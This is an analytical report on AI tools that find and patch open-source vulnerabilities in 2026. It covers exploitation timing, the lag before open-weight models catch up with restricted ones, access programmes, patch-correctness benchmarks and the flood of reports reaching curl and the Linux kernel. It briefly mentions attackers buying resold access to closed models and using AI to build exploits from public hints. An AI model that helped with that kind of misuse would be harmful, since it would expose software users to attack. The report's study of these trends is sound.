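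The timing of the study causes a bigger problem. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) points out that the main programmes for finding flaws with AI ran for only part of the period. Anthropic's Project Glasswing began in April, and Microsoft's and OpenAI's programmes appeared in May. The median time between a CVE record and the first attack was 80 days, so most attacks on flaws published in May or June would come after the study ended. Much of the increase in reported flaws also came later. Microsoft's monthly update fixed a record 206 flaws in June and then 622 in July.

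The count leaves out most of Glasswing's findings. Anthropic had reported more than 23,000, of which 126 had become published CVE records and one had a known attack. The other 99.5% may not all be serious, or even real, but nobody can measure their exploitation rate until maintainers have triaged them and someone has published them.

The study's firmest result may be that about 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, much the same as before, although the number of CVE records had grown substantially. Something other than the supply of flaws was limiting attackers, most likely the labour of turning each one into an attack. The PaperCut campaign suggests that this limit is weakening. If attackers kept exploiting 1.3% of flaws while the number of flaws doubled, they would exploit twice as many.

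### From restricted models to models anyone can download

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an internal model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit flaws on its own. Epoch AI, a research group, tracked the effect in the CVE records of 21 well-known organisations, including Linux, Apache and OpenSSL. By June, the number of high- and critical-severity flaws was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before the announcement, though Epoch AI thinks growing interest in bug-hunting may partly explain the increase. Only selected organisations could use the most capable models at the time, but *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (deSouza, 2026) called their spread to the wider public inevitable.

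The lag is the number of months between when a restricted model first reaches a given score on a test and when an open-weight model does. It is hard to measure because developers report different tests, and the models they restrict often have the fewest public results.

The best recent evidence for open-weight models comes from Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 23 October 2026. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so about five-sixths of the improvement remained, presumably because a model that is better at programming and reasoning is also better at hacking. Anyone who downloads the model can also train it further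 on the missing material.

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) dates the release of Kimi's weights to 4 November, seven months after the Mythos Preview announcement. The lag is seven months only if the two models are about equally good at this work, which a score for Kimi alone can't show. If Mythos Preview is better, the lag for its abilities is longer and hasn't ended.

Easier tasks give other estimates of the lag. A year after Murphy and Stone reported building exploits with Claude Sonnet 3.5, the PaperCut operator's open-weight agents were doing the same against real victims, although open-weight models may have been capable of it earlier. Madhavapeddy's experiment with DeepSeek V4 Pro came about four months after the Mythos announcement, but the model had a hint, which makes finding a flaw easier. A forecaster could reasonably start with a lag of four to twelve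 months and a central estimate of about seven.

Attackers don't always have to wait that long. The illegally resold access that the NCSC describes lets them use closed models while those models are still ahead of open-weight ones. In that case, safeguards like the one that stopped Madhavapeddy matter more than when the next open-weight model is released.

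## Measuring whether AI security tools reach maintainers

An attacker can download a capable model or buy resold access to a better one. Maintainers can get the same abilities legally, and AI companies have announced new ways to do so almost every month since April 2026. Most announcements include a large number, but it usually isn't the number of projects that have become safer.

### Existing, eligible, in use, or run by somebody else

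When a company builds an AI scanner that only its staff can run, the tool exists, but a volunteer who maintains an image library is not eligible to use it. The volunteer becomes eligible once the company lets maintainers sign up. The scanner is in use if the volunteer switches it on and keeps reading the results. The project can also benefit without the volunteer opening the scanner, if the company runs it on the library and sends over the findings.

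Companies often report how many maintainers are eligible for a tool, because that number is large and available on launch day. GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together* reports that more than 280,000 maintainers are eligible for its free tools, which include an AI coding assistant, secret scanning, and code scanning with suggested fixes. It also reports that GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund has supported 138 projects with a little over 200 maintainers. Many eligible maintainers presumably use the tools without having joined the fund, so the number of actual users lies somewhere between 200 and 280,000, a range too wide to use for forecasting.

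The fund's fourth session, which began in April 2026, does provide a measure of use. Of the 50 projects that took part, 92% turned on the five basic security features GitHub recommends, according to TechTargetジャパン's *OSSのセキュリティは何から？* (2026), a Japanese report. Among popular repositories, CodeQL alone had reached 13.5% in late 2022. But the 50 projects had applied to take part, and each received $10,000, a large allowance of cloud computing and three weeks of training. Because their maintainers were paid to do this work, 92% is probably close to the highest rate achievable. At 50 projects a session, GitHub would need 100 sessions to cover the 5,000 critical projects assumed earlier for OSS-Fuzz.

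### From source code to a tested fix

The current systems differ in detail but mostly work through the same steps:

1. Map the code. The system lists the files and works out which functions handle data from outside, such as a picture that a stranger has uploaded. A model can read only so much at once, so the map decides where it looks first.
2. Form a hypothesis. An agent (a model that can run tools and act over many steps) reads one part closely and makes a specific claim, for instance that a function trusts a length written in the file.
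3. Reproduce the failure. The system builds the software in an isolated environment and looks for an input that makes the predicted failure happen. Claims that never produce a failure are the likeliest false alarms.
4. Remove duplicates. Several findings may come from one mistake, and the maintainers may already know of it.
5. Draft a fix. The agent traces the failure back to its cause, which may be in a different file, and changes the code there.
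6. Test the fix. The software must still build, the failing input must no longer cause a failure, and the project's existing tests must pass.

Microsoft's system, codenamed MDASH, divides this work among more than 100 specialised agents that run on several models. The profile *MDASH* lists auditors, debaters, agents that remove duplicates, and "provers", which show that a flaw is real. Google's CodeMender also reproduces failures. It builds and runs exploits inside an isolated environment that the customer controls, according to Poireault (2026) in *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*.

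A scan like this uses a lot of computing. Anthropic's listed price for Claude Mythos Preview, its restricted model, is $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. As an invented example, suppose an agent scanning a mid-sized library reads 20 million tokens, because it rereads the same files many times, and writes 2 million. The scan would cost $500 + $250 = $750. OpenSSL received $2,000 in donations in the year before Heartbleed, which would have paid for two such scans.

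### What became of the AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that ended in 2025. AI systems had to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. Security experts had planted the flaws, so the organisers knew the total, which is unknown for ordinary software. The systems found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61% across 54 million lines of code.

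The teams then released their systems as open source, so any maintainer may use them. Nobody seems to have published a count of the volunteer projects that run one. Last year's winner, Atlantis, is also no longer a very good choice. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, September 2026) retested the top three systems on 213 repair tasks, using newer models. Atlantis fully solved 48%, Buttercup 43% and RoboDuck 30%. Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose programming agent, solved 59% with the same model that ran Buttercup and RoboDuck.

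Rules that had once helped the competition systems later held them back. One component of Atlantis confines every patch to a single function because earlier models got lost when they had more freedom. Buttercup failed to find the relevant code in nearly a quarter of its tasks and produced no patch for them. A volunteer who had spent a weekend setting up one of these systems in 2025 would have needed to replace it within a year. A project with paid staff can absorb that work, but it adds to the software a volunteer already has to maintain.

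Some of the winning team's expertise moved to Microsoft. Taesoo Kim, who led the team, now heads FORGE Labs, the research group that Microsoft's *From research to reality* connects with MDASH.

### Glasswing and the restricted models

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, named eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits, along with $4 million in cash for open-source security organisations. Participants pay the listed price once the credits run out. Individual maintainers could apply through a separate scheme, Claude for Open Source.

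In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, published the same day, Zemlin (2026), who runs the Linux Foundation, promised maintainers free access to the tools. He argued that removing the cost was the only way to spread the best AI security tools widely. Free access is necessary, but CodeQL and Dependabot are also free, and most maintainers left them off.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) announced about 150 more partner organisations in over 15 countries, from industries such as power, water and healthcare. Each has to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it gets the model. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. A library like xz might well qualify by that measure, but a lone volunteer maintainer with a personal laptop would have trouble meeting the security requirements.

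Anthropic also wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing had about 200 members by then, at most 0.2% of that number. Anthropic's announcements of April, June and August don't include the number of maintainers who had applied through Claude for Open Source or the number using the model every week.

Wider access to the next model, Claude Mythos 5, mostly did not reach volunteers. From 21 August, customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan could use it through Claude Security, which scans code the customer owns. Customers see findings with severity ratings, confidence ratings and suggested fixes, but they can't instruct the model directly, and a person must approve every patch. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that users who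 can only receive patches have much less chance to misuse the model than those who can instruct it. The same reasoning would apply to volunteers, whom Anthropic can't easily vet. For open source, however, it set up a $35 million fund of credits for organisations that help maintainers, starting with a few large pilot grants. Maintainers would therefore see Mythos 5's findings mainly through other people's reports.

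In October Anthropic replaced the partner list with three tiers of access for "qualifying security professionals", each including Mythos 5.1. It is unclear whether volunteers whose day job is web design would qualify. Those who do qualify can also lose access. In 2026 the American government issued an export control directive to suspend all access to Mythos 5 and its more widely available version, Fable 5.

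OpenAI has a similar arrangement. Its Project Daybreak made headlines in June with Patch the Planet, and its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme loosens the safeguards on its models for security work. Three security firms took part in Patch the Planet. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, notes that two of them, Calif and HackerOne, did triage, disclosure and some further searching, so specialists were running the tools on behalf of the projects. The third, Trail of Bits, had also built Buttercup.

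Maintainers who would rather run a tool themselves can use GitHub's scanning agent, which is open source and available to everyone. GitHub's researchers used it to find 24 flaws in Android apps, and *How we found 24 Android vulnerabilities* (Stubbings, 2026) explains how to run it on one's own app.

### Tools that somebody else runs

Outsiders who scan code can reach many projects quickly because they don't wait for each maintainer to decide. SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026) reports that by late June 2026 Athena, a coalition of two dozen companies led by the security firm Chainguard, had processed more than 20,000 findings and written more than 2,000 patches for 500 open-source projects. Athena plans to merge duplicate reports and send them to maintainers in batches. The Linux Foundation launched a similar coalition, Akrites, with a shared response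 team.

Athena's 500 is the number of projects it wrote patches for, not the number of patches that maintainers accepted. Athena also intends to rebuild affected projects as hardened versions before it publishes a flaw, so users of those versions may get a fix that the original project hasn't released, while everyone else would still be exposed.

#### CodeMender in OSS-Fuzz

Google began offering CodeMender to business customers on 22 July 2026 and added it to OSS-Fuzz a week later. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) describes the process. When the fuzzer finds a memory-safety flaw in a C or C++ project, OSS-Fuzz passes the crash details and the surrounding source code to CodeMender. The agent tries several explanations in parallel, settles on a root cause and writes a patch. Google tests the patch in isolation to check that it builds, stops the crash and doesn't fail any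 functionality tests. During the trial period, a Google engineer also reads each patch. The patch then arrives attached to the private bug report.

Enrolled projects receive patches automatically and can opt out in their OSS-Fuzz settings. Google also checks each project's published rules and sends no patches to projects that restrict AI-written code. This is the same "on by default" arrangement that worked for secret scanning. Görz and colleagues' count of C and C++ projects in OSS-Fuzz suggests that it covered about 500 projects on the first day. Google's AI-written fuzz targets took 15 months to reach 272.

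Covered projects receive a patch only when the fuzzer finds a bug. An established project gets about eight new bug reports a year, and OSS-Fuzz marks about a fifth of its reports as security-related, so a typical project might get one or two patches a year. For 500 projects, that is roughly 850 a year, or 300 by early December 2026. Both inputs are rough, so the real total could easily be half or twice that. Google has not said how many patches maintainers have accepted, so forecasters know that the tool reaches about 500 projects but not whether it has shortened any exposure window.

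A patch attached to a report also goes to whoever receives the reports. For xz in 2023, that was the attacker.

#### The MDASH pilot

Microsoft first used MDASH on Windows and announced it on 12 May 2026. StackScout's newsletter *Microsoft's MDASH Agentic Security System + 2 more* credits it with finding 16 Windows flaws that Microsoft patched that month. In the autumn, Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub tried it on six open-source projects: AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. The pilot reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports, according to *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026).

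People did much of the reduction. According to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, a Microsoft model did the first scan and GitHub's Security Lab removed duplicates. Seven researchers from FORGE Labs then checked by hand that each problem was real and worked out a specific fix before anyone wrote to a maintainer. They spent about two days on each project.

By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, or 56%, and 14 of the fixes had appeared in a published release. The 56% is the best acceptance figure available for AI-assisted repair of volunteer software, and it is good for the first few weeks. So far, only the 14 released fixes help the people who run the software. If the other 41 were already in the projects' public code, attackers could study them while users waited for a release.

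ImageMagick's maintainer said that it used to take 30 minutes to an hour to read and understand one security report before starting on a fix. At that rate, the 16 or 17 reports each project received on average would take 8 to 17 hours to read. Without filtering, if there were 3,000 raw findings, or 500 per project, reading them all would have taken each project's maintainers 250 to 500 hours.

It is less clear that Microsoft and GitHub can do this for everyone. If the two days spent on each of the six projects were one person's time, one pass over 5,000 projects would take 10,000 working days, or about 45 people for a year. If all seven researchers worked on each project together, it would take 70,000 working days, or about 320 people for a year. Tools may reduce that work, and Microsoft has announced a newer version of its model, but few companies would employ that many experts to check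 other people's free software.

The six projects were also easy to work with. All came from GitHub's fund, so their maintainers had recently received money and security training and were responding to email.

| Programme | Start | Who can benefit | Cost to a maintainer | Reach so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge systems | 2025 | Anyone | Model fees and upkeep | |
| GitHub's free tools | Before 2026 | Over 280,000 maintainers | None | |
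| GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund | Before 2026 | Projects that apply | None; pays $10,000 | 188 projects |
| Glasswing | April 2026 | Approved organisations | Credits, then the listed price | About 200 organisations by June |
| Claude for Open Source | In place by April 2026 | Maintainers who apply | Free, as Zemlin promised | |
| Patch the Planet | June 2026 | | | |
| Athena | June 2026 | Projects it selects | Time to review patches | Patches written for 500 projects |
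| CodeMender in OSS-Fuzz | July 2026 | C and C++ projects in OSS-Fuzz | Time to review patches | About 500 covered |
| Claude Security with Mythos 5 | August 2026 | Enterprise customers | Enterprise plan and usage | |
| MDASH pilot | Autumn 2026 | Six selected projects | Time to review reports | 6 projects, 55 fixes |

A blank cell means there is no usable figure. GitHub's fund pays maintainers to do the security work themselves, while in the other programmes with a project count, someone else does a large part of it.

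### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

A draft patch saves a maintainer time only if it is correct or its errors are easy to spot. Shen and colleagues describe a case from mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. Its compiler, which translates a program before it runs, sometimes failed to bundle a long list of values. The part of mruby that runs the translated program was written to handle a bundle, so it read the wrong memory. The developers fixed the compiler. An AI agent, given a crash report that mentioned only the part that runs the program, added a check there instead. This stopped the reported crash, but similar operations could still read the wrong memory, and mruby would now use the wrong values in some harmless programs without reporting an error.

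This is a common pattern. On an older set of 300 repair tasks, Codex changed code along the path of the crash in 81% of its patches, and in 64% of the cases where the real fix was somewhere else. It still passed 97.3% of the tasks, because the test only checked whether the reported crash still happened. About a quarter of the agents' patches on those tasks were so similar to the developers' own that the models had probably memorised them.

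Shen and colleagues built PatchBench to make both shortcuts harder. They moved old flaws into newer versions of the software and altered the surrounding code so that a remembered patch would no longer fit. They also used fuzzing to produce variants of each failing input, along with harmless inputs on which the repaired program had to give the same result as a correct repair. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the reported crash in 97.2% of the tasks but fully solved only 59.2%. On 67 of the 213 tasks, every agent failed. Raising the budget from $5 to $25 a task increased the share Codex fully solved only to 61.5%.

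Many of the failed patches did too little, such as adding a check just before the crash that another input could get around. Others were drastic, as when Buttercup removed a crash in nDPI, a tool for analysing network traffic, by deleting the feature that contained it.

The 59% probably understates how well agents do on an ordinary bug report. PatchBench includes only flaws whose real fix lies away from the path of the crash, and only 92 of the 300 older tasks were like that. A few errors inflate the figure instead. The researchers read the Codex patches that had passed every check and found that 7.1% left part of the underlying mistake in place.

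Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, reached a similar figure by another method. They collected 112 old bugs from 84 projects and scored each AI patch with the tests that the developers had written for their own fix. One bug made PHP's range function, which lists the values between two endpoints, crash on certain mixed inputs. One possible patch accepts only inputs of matching types. It stops the crash and passes all the older tests, but it also rejects a combination of a number and text that PHP deliberately allows, so websites that relied on that combination would break.

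| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed the developers' tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% |

Le and colleagues call the improvement in the right-hand column marginal. That seems too pessimistic, since the last step gained 12.5 points and the one before it 4.4. Some of the gain may come from Opus being the larger kind of model. Some sound patches may also fail the developers' tests because they differ from the original in a detail the tests check. Still, about a third of the patches from Opus 4.7 that stopped the crash failed those tests.

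The most quoted of the three studies is the least reliable. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, who work for the password manager company 1Password, had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write patches for six recent, serious flaws. *AI patches fail to fix flaws, 1Password study finds* (Tarre, 2026) reports that 53.9% of the 6,080 patches failed to fix the flaw, added a new one, or did both. Only 26.0% were complete and left the software's behaviour unchanged.

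The percentages in the 1Password study come from 6,080 attempts at only six flaws. The team chose those flaws because the real fixes were complicated, and Wheeler points out in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* that news summaries often left this out. Wheeler also summarises a rebuttal by Trail of Bits, which found that some of the prompts told the models to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to test their work. By Trail of Bits' count, 86% of 3,067 patches blocked the supplied exploit, but it admits that this figure is far too generous because a patch can stop a crash without repairing the flaw. Trail of Bits was also not a neutral reviewer, since the study used two patches from Patch the Planet as a cautionary example. Hussain, a former Trail of Bits employee, also lists arithmetic errors and missing literature in the study.

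One argument in the 1Password study survives the criticism of its numbers. Its authors wrote that judging a complicated patch often takes at least as much understanding as writing one. Let p be the share of patches that are right. A maintainer who reviews an AI patch, and writes a new one if it is wrong, spends on average

review time + (1 − p) × writing time

instead of the writing time alone. The AI patch saves time only if p is greater than the review time divided by the writing time. Suppose that writing a fix takes 3 hours and reviewing one takes 1. At PatchBench's 59%, the average is 2.2 hours, a saving of about a quarter. If the review takes 2 hours, the average is 3.2 hours and the maintainer would have done better to ignore the patch. At 1Password's 26%, even a one-hour review loses time. Human checking before the patch arrives, as in the MDASH pilot and CodeMender's trial period,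 raises p and moves some of the work to people with salaries.

The sum assumes that the maintainer notices every bad patch. In OSS-Fuzz, an unnoticed bad patch could be worse than no patch, because ClusterFuzz will mark a bug as fixed even if the patch only treats the symptom, and the report becomes public 30 days later. An attacker could then read about a flaw whose cause is still in the code. The fuzzer keeps running, so it may find another way to trigger the flaw first. Google's engineers are meant to catch such patches, but Google describes their review as a temporary measure.

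None of the three studies tested a Mythos-class model, so the patches that Glasswing's partners get may be better. Experienced maintainers also generally think better of AI-written patches than they used to. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer who was sceptical at first, told Zemlin that some were "pretty good", which Zemlin considers high praise.

### Months from first use to routine use

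A forecaster needs a definition of routine use to compare large firms with volunteer projects. One definition that works for all four levels is that a maintainer or an outsider has run the tool on most of a project's releases in the past three months. By this standard, the gap varies a great deal depending on who runs the tool.

| Tool | First restricted use | Large firms | Volunteer projects |
|---|---|---|---|
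| Claude Mythos Preview, used directly | About March 2026 | About 3 months | More than 8 months |
| MDASH | By May 2026 | Microsoft itself, from the start | More than 6 months |
| CodeMender, run by Google | Before July 2026 | On sale 22 July 2026 | On by default 29 July 2026 |

Some Glasswing partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks when Anthropic announced it in April. By 2 June, many were using it to write patches and check new code before release. Anthropic is the only source for this and didn't define "many", but three months is plausible for companies with security teams and free credits. As of early December, about nine months after the start, there is still no published count of volunteer maintainers who regularly use a Mythos model. The 8 months in the table are therefore a lower limit, and the true figure could be years.

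Microsoft took about six months to go from scanning Windows to scanning six volunteer projects, each of which received one round of reports. A single scan isn't routine use, so six months is also a lower limit on the delay before routine use.

CodeMender reached volunteer maintainers a week after it reached paying customers because Google already ran the fuzzers, had a private channel to each project and could enable the service on the projects' behalf. This route doesn't reach projects outside OSS-Fuzz, code in languages it doesn't support or flaws that a fuzzer can't trigger. If there are 5,000 critical projects, it covers about a tenth of them.

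For everyone else, the lag is longer than the roughly seven months that open-weight models seem to need to catch up with restricted ones. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, and might release them without safeguards. A volunteer could download such a model on the same day as an attacker, but would need a machine able to run it and enough free time to check its findings.

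## Measuring whether maintainers can process what AI finds

Checking a finding takes far longer than generating one, and Daniel Stenberg has kept the best public record of how much longer. He founded the data transfer tool curl nearly thirty years ago, still leads it, and estimates that there are perhaps thirty billion copies of it in phones, cars, televisions and printers. curl is better staffed than most projects. Stenberg works on it full-time, and its security team has seven experienced maintainers, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025). A load that strains curl would probably overwhelm a project with one or two maintainers.

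### From invented flaws to real ones

In April 2019 curl set up a bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. By July 2025 it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine flaws, according to Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). By then people were also asking chatbots to find flaws in curl and submitting whatever came back. Stenberg's talk *Open Source Security in spite of AI* (2026) describes one report about a function that did not exist. The chatbot had also made up the crash and the debugging session that supposedly showed it.

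Stenberg calls such reports "slop". In the first half of 2025, they made up about a fifth of submissions, and only about 5% of submissions described a genuine flaw. Three or four people each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report, so even a worthless one took 1.5 to 12 hours of work. Some of those people had only three hours a week for curl.

In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg announced that bounty payments would stop on 31 January. The project tried taking reports through GitHub but disliked it. On 1 March it went back to HackerOne, which had run the bounty, but without paying for reports, and the reports it received from then on were different.

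| Period | Reports a week | False reports made with AI | Confirmed flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | about 2 | about 20% | about 5% |
| September 2025 | 3 to 4 | | |
| Winter 2025–26 | | 30–70% | |
| Spring 2026 | more than 7 | almost none | 15–16% |
| A few days in October 2026 | about 70, at that pace | almost none | |

Between the first half of 2025 and spring 2026, the number of reports rose about three and a half times and the number of genuine flaws about eleven times, from roughly one every ten weeks to one a week. A forecaster who tracks only reports would therefore underestimate how fast the real work grew.

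The reports got better around the time the bounty ended, but AI models also improved over those months, so the cause is unclear. The number of reports rose when the payments stopped, so closing a bounty doesn't reliably reduce the load on maintainers, though it may discourage people who hope for easy money.

Most reports that aren't false still don't describe vulnerabilities. In the first ten months of 2026, about 43% of curl's reports concerned what Stenberg calls "just a bug", a real mistake that doesn't affect security. About two-fifths were neither bugs of this kind nor confirmed vulnerabilities. Many of these presumably described behaviour that curl's documentation already warns about, or duplicated a report from someone else who had run the same tool.

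### What one report costs

For each report, curl's maintainers verify the claim, assess its severity, write a patch, work out which version introduced the mistake, write a public advisory and discuss all of this with the reporter. In a talk on 6 October 2026, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg said this takes "hours to days per issue" and that better reports take longer. Maintainers can dismiss a made-up crash as soon as they try to reproduce it, but they have to think through a correct account of an odd interaction between two rarely used options.

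Stenberg also said that once the team has confirmed a flaw, the fix is usually quick. Automatic patches can therefore save a project like curl only limited time, because most of the work is deciding whether there is anything to fix. The reports now often include a reproducer, a small program that triggers the problem, which maintainers can turn into a test. Making one used to be among the harder parts of a reporter's job. But the reports also run to hundreds of lines and often explain the same thing several times.

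If the 2025 estimate of 1.5 to 12 hours per report still holds, seven reports a week take about 10 to 84 hours, and seventy take 105 to 840. The team's seven people, most of whom have other jobs, could hardly find 105 hours a week and could not find 840. The time needed per report has probably fallen a little for duplicates and risen for all others.

Checking findings also costs far more than searching for them. In the October talk, Stenberg quoted Contrast Security, which had scanned a business application of 1.8 million lines with AI for $315 and got 3,560 findings. The company calculated that reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, before any fixes. Contrast sells security tools, and its half-hour figure is an assumption, though a low one by curl's standards.

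Maintainers have to check even a careful AI report. In spring 2026 Stenberg accepted an offer to use Claude Mythos Preview and signed a contract, but he never got access, and someone who already had it scanned curl instead. The report of 6 May listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in 178,000 lines of code. After some hours of work, the security team accepted only one as a vulnerability, of low severity. Three of the others were documented behaviour, and one was just a bug. Stenberg was grateful for the report, which also described about twenty ordinary bugs well, but he concluded that the excitement about the model had been mostly marketing.

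### Taking July off

In *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg wrote that by late May security reports took up almost the whole day, and that a spouse had expressed concern about the hours for the first time. The project had a record twelve confirmed flaws waiting for its next release, with half the release cycle left. It expected to publish at least 60 in 2026, compared with 188 in its whole history up to May. Stenberg also admitted to envying projects that had once shipped a disastrous bug, because some of them, such as OpenSSL, got money and staff afterwards.

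curl then stopped accepting vulnerability reports for the whole of July. The project assigns its own CVE numbers, and the rules for organisations that do so require an answer within 72 hours for some critical flaws. Stenberg replied that curl could ignore them anyway. No emergency came up, the maintainers caught up on features and documentation, and several other projects followed the example. Customers with support contracts still got help during the break, which might have given worried companies a reason to buy one. None did.

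Nobody yet knows whether the pause did any harm. A flaw that a friendly researcher found on 1 July had to wait until 3 August before curl would look at it. The race formula gives a 0.5% to 15% chance that an attacker found the same flaw during that extra wait, depending on which of the earlier rediscovery rates applies. That is a modest risk to take to keep seven maintainers from quitting, though curl's users were not consulted about it.

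In a weekly email of 13 September, Stenberg reported having cleared the inbox and confirmed 13 flaws, but half a dozen new reports had then arrived. By 25 September, 22 flaws were waiting for the next release, and Aisle, a security firm that scans code with AI, had sent another 160 bugs that were not vulnerabilities. On a Saturday in October, Stenberg sat down to catch up, but about ten new reports a day arrived over that weekend and the days after it, according to his email of 24 October. The curl team's capacity, c in the queue model, is therefore probably between one report a day, which it handled with difficulty, and ten, which led it to change its rules.

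### Reports in public

Since 26 October, people who find flaws of low or medium severity in curl have had to report them in its public issue tracker, while reports of high and critical flaws stay private. Stenberg (2026) called the change a survival measure in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. Over 90% of submissions in recent years fell below "high", so the change affects nearly all reports. Stenberg didn't expect each report to take less work, but hoped that more people would share the work and that outsiders would spot incomplete fixes before a release.

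Stenberg acknowledges that the change lengthens the exposure window. Attackers can now read about a flaw as soon as somebody reports it, while the fixed release may be weeks away. curl normally publishes a release every eight weeks, so even users who update promptly may be exposed for most of two months. If AI can build an exploit from a hint, as Madhavapeddy's experiment suggested, attackers can easily find hints in the public tracker.

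Stenberg defends the choice by arguing that these flaws are minor and that researchers almost never understate their findings. That seems right for single flaws, but attackers sometimes combine several minor ones, a risk the October talk mentions. Curl also did the opposite of the usual advice, which is to keep more secret, but a project that runs out of time for private discussion may have no other way to get help.

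The old procedure still worked quite well for a serious flaw. On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a memory error that could, in rare circumstances, let a malicious server run commands on the machine connecting to it. The security team confirmed the flaw within hours, rated it "high", and shortened the release cycle from eight weeks to six. The fix came out on 14 October, 29 days after the report. Stenberg deliberately took most of that time to avoid introducing mistakes in a rush.

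### Other projects

curl's experience is not unusual. After a quick and admittedly unscientific poll in April, Stenberg listed 28 projects whose developers saw the same trend, including git, Python, Wireshark and the Linux kernel. The kernel's private security list used to get two or three reports a week. In 2026, by the developer Willy Tarreau's estimate, it got between five and ten a day, at least a tenfold increase. Most were correct, and the list brought in more maintainers to handle them. The kernel has thousands of developers to draw on. A two-person library does not. Large companies have also cut back, and in October 2026 Google paused a bounty programme of its own.

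A Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers covers a wider group, but it asked about proposed code changes, not security reports. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* that respondents estimated about one in four changes was low quality or AI-generated, and close to one in three in projects with more than 50 contributors. Maintainers of those large projects now worry more about burnout than about code quality, which is still the main worry on small projects.

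The survey's one-in-four estimate combines bad changes with AI-made ones, so it includes good patches written with AI. It also relies on busy respondents' impressions rather than a count. The difference between large and small projects is more surprising. Extra reviewers don't seem to protect a project, probably because large projects are better known and attract more strangers. The number of maintainers alone is therefore a poor predictor of which projects will fall behind.

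### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Anthropic publishes the largest record of what happens to AI-found flaws after they are reported. Its models search open-source code and flag candidates, which are distinct crashes or suspected flaws. Six outside security firms reproduce some of the candidates, judge their severity and write reports on those that prove real. Anthropic sends other findings to maintainers without this check, sometimes because the maintainers asked for them. It then counts the replies and patches.

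The November figures below come from Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard. The May figures come from Anthropic's first Glasswing update, VulnCheck and the Atlantic Council. The daily rates cover the 164 days between the two dates.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Added per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | | 6,376 | |
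| Confirmed by those firms | | 6,009 | |
| Reported after review | 467 | 1,862 | 9 |
| Reported directly, without review | 1,129 | 3,225 | 13 |
| All reports | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | | 3,635 | |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 3 |

Every day, the models added about 91 candidates, Anthropic reported 21 flaws and maintainers patched 3. The patched share of all reports rose from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched reports tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. If Anthropic stopped reporting today and maintainers kept the same pace, they would need nearly four years to patch the remaining reports.

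The reporting rate depends on how fast maintainers can work. By May, some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that its staff consider how many reports a maintainer already has before sending more. The outside firms have also confirmed many bugs that nobody has reported yet. Anthropic is therefore deliberately keeping the rate low, at 21 a day, but an attacker who runs a similar model has no reason to wait.

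The average of 7.5 reports per project probably hides large differences between projects. By November Anthropic had publicly listed fewer than 100 CVE records from the programme, and three projects accounted for more than a third of them: the encryption library wolfSSL, the remote desktop program FreeRDP and the office suite LibreOffice. Those three may only have finished the process more quickly, or a few projects may get dozens of reports while most get one or two.

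### What the 12% leaves out

The 12% does not mean that maintainers ignore seven out of eight dangerous flaws. There are several reasons for this, some suggesting that the share they ignore is smaller and others that it is larger.

Nearly two-thirds of the reports went out unchecked, and Anthropic warns that these may include false positives. Some will never get a patch because they don't need one. Many others are recent. At 21 reports a day, around 1,900 had not yet reached the 90-day limit on 2 November. The count also misses some patches, because maintainers may fix a flaw without publishing an advisory or replying, and Anthropic then has to search for the fix with Claude.

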